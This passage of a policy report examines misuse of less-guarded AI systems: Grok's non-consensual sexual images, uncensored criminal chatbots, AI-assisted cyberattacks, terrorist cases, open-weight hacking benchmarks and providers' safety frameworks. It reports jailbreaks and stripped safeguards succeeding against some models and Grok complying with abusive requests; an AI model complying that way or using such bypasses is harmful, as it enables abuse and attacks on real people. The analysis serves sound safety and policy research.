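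Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first country to do so. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, Malaysia lifted its own on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February.

xAI tightened Grok in stages, and each stage left gaps. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account on X from making images for people without a paid subscription, but anyone could still use X's own editing button or Grok's website and app. Virginia argues that this change "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January the company announced that X users could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Later that month, paying X users and people using the separate app and website could still do so. By 19 March the app and website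 also required a subscription for making images.

These limits did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, told investors that legal risks from Grok could cost it more than €460 million.

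xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. It told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police, as reported by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. In July it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026). The lawsuit illustrates an advantage of hosted systems, since a company has little chance of identifying someone who misuses a downloaded model.

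### Did weak safeguards cause the flood of images?

Grok's case gives the strongest grounds in this section for blaming weak safeguards. Virginia alleges that most major developers designed their products to prevent users from making sexualised images, and that xAI chose not to. Grok's published instructions included the direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily imply a minor. According to Vergnolle, internal documents suggest that the team responsible for preventing serious harms had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year.

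The comparison with deepfake websites also supports a causal link. People who wanted such images could already have used those sites before December 2025. Grok produced far more of them, so it probably drew in many people who would never have looked for a specialist site.

But Grok also had a very large audience. It worked inside a social network, was free at first, and posted its results under the victim's own photo, where other users could see them and copy the idea. A tool with equally weak refusals but no audience would probably have produced far fewer images. The effects of the weak refusals and the large audience cannot be separated using the counts alone. Stronger refusals would still have stopped many of the images, because each one depended on Grok agreeing to make it.

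Virginia's and Oregon's claims about xAI's motives remain allegations, and OPB notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports. Virginia calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". xAI's marketing supports that description for adult sexual content, but it does not prove that anyone at the company wanted images of children or of people who had not consented.

Investigations have moved much more slowly than the images did.

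| Authority | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Opened 26 January 2026; undecided in early December |
| Ofcom, the UK regulator | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Opened 12 January; narrowed 14 October; no decision on a breach |
| Paris prosecutors | Alleged abuse of algorithms and data, later also sexual deepfakes | Investigating judges took over in May |
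| Canada's privacy commissioner | Privacy law | Found in June that Grok had violated it |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection law | Sued on 23 November |

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentions Grok as a risk. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on X as a low risk.

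The British case covers X but not xAI, the company that made Grok, because Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts. It found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case for now. If Ofcom finds that X broke its duties on illegal content, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

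Musk did not appear when French prosecutors summoned him in April. They have since asked judges to place him, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Virginia is suing SpaceX and seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, accuses the company of promoting its products as safe while failing to stop Grok from producing the images.

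### Chatbots sold to criminals

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for a chatbot that "answers requests without moral or ethical restrictions". The seller charged $35 to $75 a month on the forum but $22 to about $47 on its own website, and Sophos could not explain the difference. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program that would let an attacker control someone else's computer, it supplied code and an explanation in Russian.

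The researchers did not run the code, so they don't know whether it works. Their test confirms that the service accepts requests to write malicious software, but not that anyone has bought a subscription or used its output in an attack.

The seller claims to have its own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If so, customers are paying for something similar to what they could download for free, though many would still find it easier than running a model themselves. Sophos also notes that such a service should last longer than a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude, which stops working when the provider fixes it.

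Sophos concludes that services like this let less skilled people do what once took an experienced developer. That is plausible, but one untested program is weak evidence. A beginner who receives malicious code still has to get it onto a victim's machine, avoid detection and make money from it.

Other criminals avoid paying for commercial criminal chatbots. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were guiding newcomers and sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. They are better evidence than a laboratory test because they show criminals taking an interest without prompting from researchers. However, there were only 32 listings, and they don't show that anyone carried out an attack.

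Sexual content involving children is different because the chatbot's output can itself be illegal. Lin and colleagues report that people have used uncensored models for erotic role-play that includes such content. This misuse requires no technical skill or further step to cause harm, because the text itself is what the offender wants.

10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, which shows what developers built but provides little information about victims. Developers usually made an application malicious through the instructions, tools and design they added to an ordinary model stripped of its safeguards. One developer, for example, built two hacking tools on the same family of models. The tools had a combined 226 stars on GitHub, which suggests some interest but doesn't show whether anyone used them in attacks.

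### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre provided stronger evidence of actual attacks. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models.

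Only part of this counts as misuse of less-guarded systems, because an attacker who buys resold access may be using a mainstream model with its refusals and filters still in place. The agency's finding covers both resold access and open models, so it cannot show how many attacks relied on open models.

Attackers may also have chosen open models for their low price, which would matter to someone attacking thousands of targets even if closed models complied as often. The attacker would not necessarily need a copy with its safeguards removed, since GLM-5.2 as released refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

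The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This makes it harder to blame weak refusals for any particular break-in, because the victim's weak security was usually a cause as well. Cheaper attacks still matter, though, because an attacker who can try ten times as many companies for the same money will break into more of the poorly defended ones.

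Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the monthly total would be about 1,600, roughly eight times the spring level. AI is a suspected factor in many of the breaches, but victims usually report what they lost and may not know which model the attacker used, if any.

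### Terrorist plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These totals combine mainstream assistants with less-guarded systems, so they don't show how many cases involved each. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the city's Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT, a mainstream assistant, while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and warned him against harmful activity. In other cases, the authorities have not named the tool. After the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, federal investigators said only that the bomber had used an AI chat program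 to research explosives.

Most cases on the list probably involved mainstream assistants, because far more people use them. If terrorists chose chatbots the way the general public does, models stripped of safeguards would account for few cases, even if they were more dangerous to the public per user. The 70 deaths are therefore not a reliable count of deaths linked to less-guarded AI.

The death toll also doesn't measure how many deaths AI caused. An attacker may have asked a chatbot about something minor, or something a web search would have answered just as well. With roughly 30 cases, one or two very deadly attacks could account for a large share of the total. To estimate AI's contribution, investigators would have to find out what each attacker learned from it and whether that changed the attack.

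The list also lags behind events. Tech Against Terrorism notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. Production of stripped models rose sharply in November 2025, so many plots involving the newer ones would not yet have reached court by July 2026.

Experts disagree about how useful AI will be to terrorists. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They note that many predicted threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple, adaptable technology. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion about models stripped of safety controls, which are cheap, adaptable and hard to observe.

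That reply is persuasive about price and privacy, but less so about simplicity. A mainstream chatbot opens in a browser, while a strong model with its safeguards removed needs expensive hardware or a host willing to run it. Small models are easy to install, but they contain less knowledge and make more mistakes. The known cases do not settle the argument because they provide little evidence of which tools people considered and rejected.

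### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

In tests, some models will provide dangerous information about biology, but it is harder to establish whether a person without training could use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet, and asked both to carry out a core set of biology tasks.

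The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the set. About 5.2% of people with models did, compared with 6.6% of those without, or roughly four people compared with five. This is much better evidence about practical ability than a benchmark, because participants had to do the work as well as understand an explanation of it.

The trial is weaker evidence that models give no help at all. So few people in either group finished that a trial of this size could not reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times (a substantial help).

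The trial also did not test later models, and models have changed a great deal since mid-2025. Anthropic judged Fable 5 capable of providing significant uplift in biology. If open-weight models have advanced in biology as they have in hacking, people can now download models more capable than those in the trial and remove their refusals.

The trial measured the value of having a model at all, not the difference between guarded and less-guarded models, so it cannot show how much safeguards reduce the danger. The novices may also differ from the people who worry biosecurity experts most. Someone with a biology degree already has some of the manual skill that novices lack and might gain more from good advice, as might a small group with months to practise.

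Evidence of real attempts is scarce. The chikungunya grant application that Anthropic blocked shows that such requests occur, but not that the person could have carried out the research or that a less-guarded model has ever helped anyone do something similar.

### Why private use leaves few traces

Anthropic could report that case only because the request passed through its systems. The provider of a hosted chatbot usually has the user's account, payment record and stored conversations, which police can request. A model running on someone's laptop sends nothing to a provider, so the only record may be on the laptop, if the program saved one.

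For such a case to become public, the police must catch the offender and find the right device. They must also recover the conversations, identify the model that produced them and disclose it, usually in court. If any step fails, the case is either missing from the public record or recorded as one that didn't involve AI.

Suppose 50 offenders used mainstream assistants and 50 used stripped models at home. If investigators identified the tool for half of the first group but only one in 25 of the second, a public list of cases would contain 25 cases involving mainstream assistants and two involving stripped models. A reader might wrongly conclude that criminals rarely use stripped models.

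The list would look much the same if only two offenders had used models stripped of safeguards and police had identified both. The short list and the difficulty of detecting other cases therefore cannot prove either that less-guarded models are safe or that they are secretly doing great damage. Either claim needs other evidence, such as what criminals discuss on forums or what investigators find on seized computers.

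The same bias affects the evidence on image abuse. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted so many of them in public. Similar images that someone makes at home with an open-weight generator and never shares will not appear in any count. Grok may therefore be the best-documented case because of its visibility as well as its scale.

Cyberattacks are easier to notice, because the victim's systems often keep a record even when the attacker's do not. But the record may not identify the model. Hugging Face had detailed records of the July 2026 intrusion, but it learned whose AI was responsible only because OpenAI recognised its own models' work. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model on private machines, no company would have been able to do that.

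## Does a strict provider prevent misuse if a laxer model will help?

A strict provider prevents some misuse even when laxer models are available. Some of the people it refuses will give up, and some of those who keep looking won't find a model that can do what they want. How much it prevents depends mainly on how many people switch and how capable the alternatives are.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that is about to publish a permissive model. The model's marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond that of existing tools. The release adds little if people can already download an equally capable and permissive model, but it could add a lot if the nearest alternative is much weaker.

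### A small model of switching

Suppose that everyone who wants help with something harmful starts by asking a strict chatbot. It refuses a share r of them and helps the rest. Of the people it refuses, a share s try another system, and q is the chance that this other system can and will help. The share of all misusers who end up with help, H, is then:

H = (1 − r) + r·s·q

The term (1 − r) covers people whom the strict chatbot helps by mistake, and r·s·q covers people who get help elsewhere after a refusal. The numbers below are illustrative, with q set to 0.8.

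| Share of refused users who switch | Misusers who get help if r = 0.90 | If r = 0.95 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 24.4% | 20.2% | 16% |
| s = 0.8 | 67.6% | 65.8% | 64% |

With the same 90% refusal rate, the strict chatbot stops about three-quarters of misusers from getting help if few of them switch to a laxer one, but only a third if most do.

If the refusal rate r rises from 90% to 95%, the provider refuses another five misusers in every hundred, but some of them will get help elsewhere. The share stopped is 1 − s·q, which is 84% if a fifth of refused users switch and 36% if four-fifths do. The increase therefore stops 4.2 more people per hundred in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

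Switching also raises the number of legitimate users blocked for each attacker who goes without help. In the earlier example of two filters, the stricter one blocked about 266 more legitimate users for each extra attacker it stopped. If four-fifths of those attackers switched to a laxer model, only 36% would go without help, including some who switched. The stricter filter would then block about 740 more legitimate users for each extra attacker left without help.

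A new permissive model does more damage when other providers are strict, because it raises the share of misusers who get help by r·s times the increase in q. If it raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 while r is 0.9 and s is 0.8, another 14.4% of misusers get help. If the first chatbot had refused only 20% of them (r = 0.2), the same release would add just 3.2%, because most misusers would already have had help.

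Marginal risk also depends on what a developer compares its model with. A developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond that of a model a rival released last month, and the next developer can say the same. If ten releases each raise q by 0.05, none looks important, but together they raise q from 0.3 to 0.8.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all misusers alike, although the most dangerous ones are probably the most willing to switch. Suppose that 80 of 100 misusers are casual and 20 are determined, and that 10% of the casual users and 90% of the determined ones would switch. With r at 0.9 and q at 0.8, refusals stop about 66 casual users but only five determined ones. If the determined group causes most of the harm, the strict provider has prevented much less harm than the total of 71 suggests.

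The formula also counts only one request per person. If a chatbot refuses 90% of requests and each attempt is independent, a person who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a user may learn from each refusal, while the provider may notice the pattern and close the account.

Detection is a more serious omission. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that logging deterred attackers from using closed models even when they could get past the refusals. If the attackers were discovered later, the provider's records would expose their methods and targets. Saxe writes that GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June 2026 because an attacker can run it privately on eight data-centre chips. An attacker who switches from a hosted model to a private one may get no more help than before, but investigators lose the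 provider's records.

Some attackers therefore never ask the strict chatbot, so its refusal rate doesn't affect them. Saxe does not estimate how many. Logging hasn't deterred everyone, since some of the attackers behind the autumn 2026 rise in attacks used illicitly resold access to models.

### Who switches after a refusal?

No study has measured how many misusers try another system after a refusal, but cases in earlier sections provide some evidence. Deepfake websites were already available when Grok began to undress women on request, yet the five largest together produced only about one image for every 84 from Grok. Most people who used Grok this way had apparently not looked for a specialist site. For casual misuse like this, s is probably low, and a strict provider can prevent most of the harm on its own service.

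Professionals under pressure readily switch models. Hugging Face's security team moved to GLM-5.2 during an attack, and Andrew Ng's team finished its code review with two open-weight models. Both teams had legitimate purposes, but a criminal who expects to make money from a break-in has a similar reason to keep looking for a model that will help.

Switching is harder when the task needs a large model. A reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in large numbers, and suggested that big models are still difficult to run privately, while companies that host them may monitor their customers. This is one person's guess, but it identifies a real obstacle. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported that attackers' skill still limits what they gain from open models, even as the barrier to entry falls.

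### Why the capability gap matters

The chance that an alternative model will help, q, depends on whether it refuses and whether it is capable enough. With open-weight models, refusals are rarely the obstacle because users can remove them, so q depends mostly on capability.

When a closed model gains an ability that no open-weight model has, q for that task is close to zero, and each refusal prevents nearly as much misuse as it would if no laxer model existed. q stays low until an open-weight model gains the same ability, and the time this takes is the capability gap. For tasks that open-weight models have long been able to do, such as writing phishing emails, q is already high. Strict refusals therefore prevent the most misuse when they cover the newest abilities.

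AISI measured the gap for hacking in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

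The two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on only two open-weight models, so the evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but doesn't establish it. AISI gives less weight to the network simulations because it has fewer of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The result covers only hacking, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

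AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### Kimi K3 falls short, with one exception

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test of how quickly open-weight models would catch up. AISI and CAISI evaluated it together and published preliminary results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

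ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
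| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Much higher than K3 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' outside safeguards to compare the models' full abilities, so members of the public would get less help from the American ones.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which its averages don't show. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route its designers built on purpose, so a real network should usually be harder to attack.

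An attacker cares more about the best attempt than the average one. If K3's true success rate were 10%, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the 10% figure comes from one success in only ten attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later, after a delay for safety testing. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI judged it better at hacking than any other open-weight model.

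Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by this test, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release was available to anyone with enough hardware five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

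Other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong, though not equal to the best closed models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on Z.ai's own published scores for GLM-5.3 and the newer Mythos 5. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

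| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Best open model so far |

Z.ai's figures suggest that the gap is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. This favours defenders somewhat, because a software company that finds a flaw can fix it without building an attack. It may also explain why SecureWorld's *Alert* said in June that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, while AISI placed the same model months behind the best closed ones.

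Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's comparison implies a gap of less than five months, but it covers one kind of task, while the index Barry used combines several benchmarks. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up on building exploits while remaining further behind overall.

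GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 160 gigabytes, roughly a ninth of what K3 needs. That is still too much for an ordinary laptop, but a small company or a successful criminal group could afford suitable hardware.

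In Fasano and colleagues' simulations, the simple techniques that never worked on Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. Someone whom Claude refuses can use them on GLM-5.3 and will probably get help, if the model is capable of the task.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and these results make a rival's product look dangerous and support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic has had ample opportunity to train Claude against simple, familiar techniques. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability is more secure, since CAISI, Irregular and Z.ai all describe an unusually capable model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, which a purely self-interested account might have left out.

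### What did defenders do with the head start?

The months before open-weight models catch up are useful only if defenders use them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

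The head start applied to a real advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. People underestimated the jump because many early benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is the best available evidence that restricting the model achieved something, but finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has written a fix and they have installed it. The figure does not show how many of the flaws had been fixed on users' systems when GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, or how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

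The last step, installing the fixes, may be the slowest. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit publicly known flaws that many organisations had not yet patched. A fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Organisations that install updates late may have gained little from the 10,000 discoveries.

Politics also shortened the head start. Mythos 5 was suspended in June, and two weeks passed before the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, mostly critical infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms. Those two weeks were about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which was less than five months.

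A list of approved users also leaves out most of the organisations that attackers might target. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that such lists cover a few hundred organisations and that providers cannot predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, got vetted access to OpenAI's models only after the intrusion.

ORF Middle East also argues that restrictions have moved frontier AI development elsewhere without reducing attacks. The effect on attacks is hard to test, since nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. ORF Middle East also overstates the restrictions' role in moving development, because Chinese developers already led in open-weight models before April and had strong commercial reasons to publish them.

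The switching model helps show how much a head start could be worth. Suppose that defenders fix enough flaws to make 30% of otherwise successful attacks fail. If four-fifths of refused attackers switch, H is 67.6%, and the fixes reduce the share who get help and succeed to at most 47.3%. Better refusals could not achieve that, because even perfect refusals would only lower H to 64%. If only a fifth of refused attackers switch, perfect refusals and the fixes do about equally well. The more easily attackers can switch, the more a provider should care about what defenders do with its model.

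### Saxe's case for wider access

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that companies should make their most capable closed models widely available for security work, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. Attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind the closed ones, so Saxe thinks strict limits mostly hold back defenders.

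Saxe thinks defenders can win a race in which both sides have good AI. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They also have more to gain from adopting AI, because most of them are losing now, while a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

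Saxe lists the weaknesses behind most break-ins, including administration pages open to the internet, missing two-step logins and old software with known flaws. This slightly weakens the argument for wider access, because organisations have known how to fix these problems for years but often lacked the staff or the will. A better model might do some of the work for them, but someone still has to decide to use it, and attackers can use one whether or not their targets do.

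The switching model also shows where Saxe's proposal would have the greatest downside. Suppose a provider relaxes its rules on security work, so that it refuses 50% of attackers instead of 90%. The table is based on the assumption that monitoring catches none of the attackers the provider now helps.

| Situation | Attackers who get help before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most switch, and open models are capable (s = 0.8, q = 0.8) | 67.6% | 82% | 14.4 points |
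| Few switch, and open models are capable (s = 0.2, q = 0.8) | 24.4% | 58% | 33.6 points |
| No open model can do the task (q = 0) | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

Saxe's argument is therefore strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have and for attackers who switch readily. It is weakest for a new ability such as Mythos Preview's in April, when attackers had no other model to turn to. Good monitoring would lower all three increases, but only if it caught people before they had what they needed.

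In a June essay, Saxe called GLM-5.2 an emergency and predicted a black market in access to open-weight models. But in another essay on 1 July, Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling", because attackers had mostly used AI to improve existing methods. The rise in attacks that autumn gives some support to both essays, because attackers used cheap open models, but mostly for familiar kinds of attack.

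Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. The essay describes a hypothetical world in which 80% of AI use in democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, some of them executing commands on important servers. Saxe says this danger dramatically outweighs the help that American open models would give attackers, but offers no estimate of either.

Publishing weights is much riskier than widening access to a hosted model, because the developer can't take the weights back. An American open-weight model that was no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little to q, but a better one would raise q permanently.

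### Is the alarm about open weights justified?

In April 2026, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the reaction to Mythos Preview had gone too far. Critics feared that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before the world's computer systems were ready for it. Lambert replied that they were reducing many unknowns to a simple policy of restricting open models, and that this could leave defenders worse prepared. He also pointed out that people had made similar warnings years earlier, when OpenAI held back a much weaker model.

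The earlier false alarm was about an older OpenAI model that could write plausible text. It is a reason to demand evidence, but it has little bearing on Mythos Preview, which built working attacks in tests.

Part of what the critics expected happened less than five months later, when an open-weight model with similar results at building exploits arrived. By then Lambert was calling the spread of strong hacking abilities inevitable, according to an article on TraeAI. This is consistent with the April essay, because someone who thinks the spread is inevitable will see little point in trying to prevent it.

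Tom Uren had reached a similar conclusion in Lawfare in June. He called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Better security is valuable whichever side is right. But even if an ability will inevitably spread, its spread can be delayed, and each month of delay gives defenders more time to install fixes.

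Three days after GLM-5.3's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated.

The same GLM-5.3 release gave defenders a cheaper tool. According to TraeAI's article, Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. A small software company that Glasswing would never have admitted can now run that kind of check itself. If the code is public, attackers can scan it too, so the company benefits only if it finds the flaw and gets the fix to its customers first.

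## How do less-guarded rivals change the rules providers set?

A provider with less-guarded rivals can loosen its own rules, relax them only for approved users, or keep them and press its rivals to do the same. The leading providers have done all three since 2025. Worry about rivals clearly shaped their written policies on catastrophic risks, but most changes to what chatbots will write followed scandals, user complaints or investor pressure.

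### What safety frameworks allow when a rival is lax

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which dangerous abilities in a model trigger which safeguards. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all address competitors, but in different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model whose abilities it rates "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism.

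The duty to announce is the most useful condition, because OpenAI would break its own policy if it lowered its requirements quietly. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement. Staying more protective than a rival also guarantees little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the framework on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now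 separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's policy as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if somebody else does so first. That is broadly right for the most capable models. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two cases. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all of its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if one close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause then, but does not commit to one.

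Both promises cover only what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its present protections, whatever its rivals do, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. A competitor with weaker safeguards therefore gives Anthropic no stated reason to remove the filters on Fable 5's biology answers.

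Google considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, lists what the company weighs when a model could seriously help with weapons, hacking or large-scale manipulation. One factor is the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google leaves this factor off the matching list for models that could accelerate AI research.

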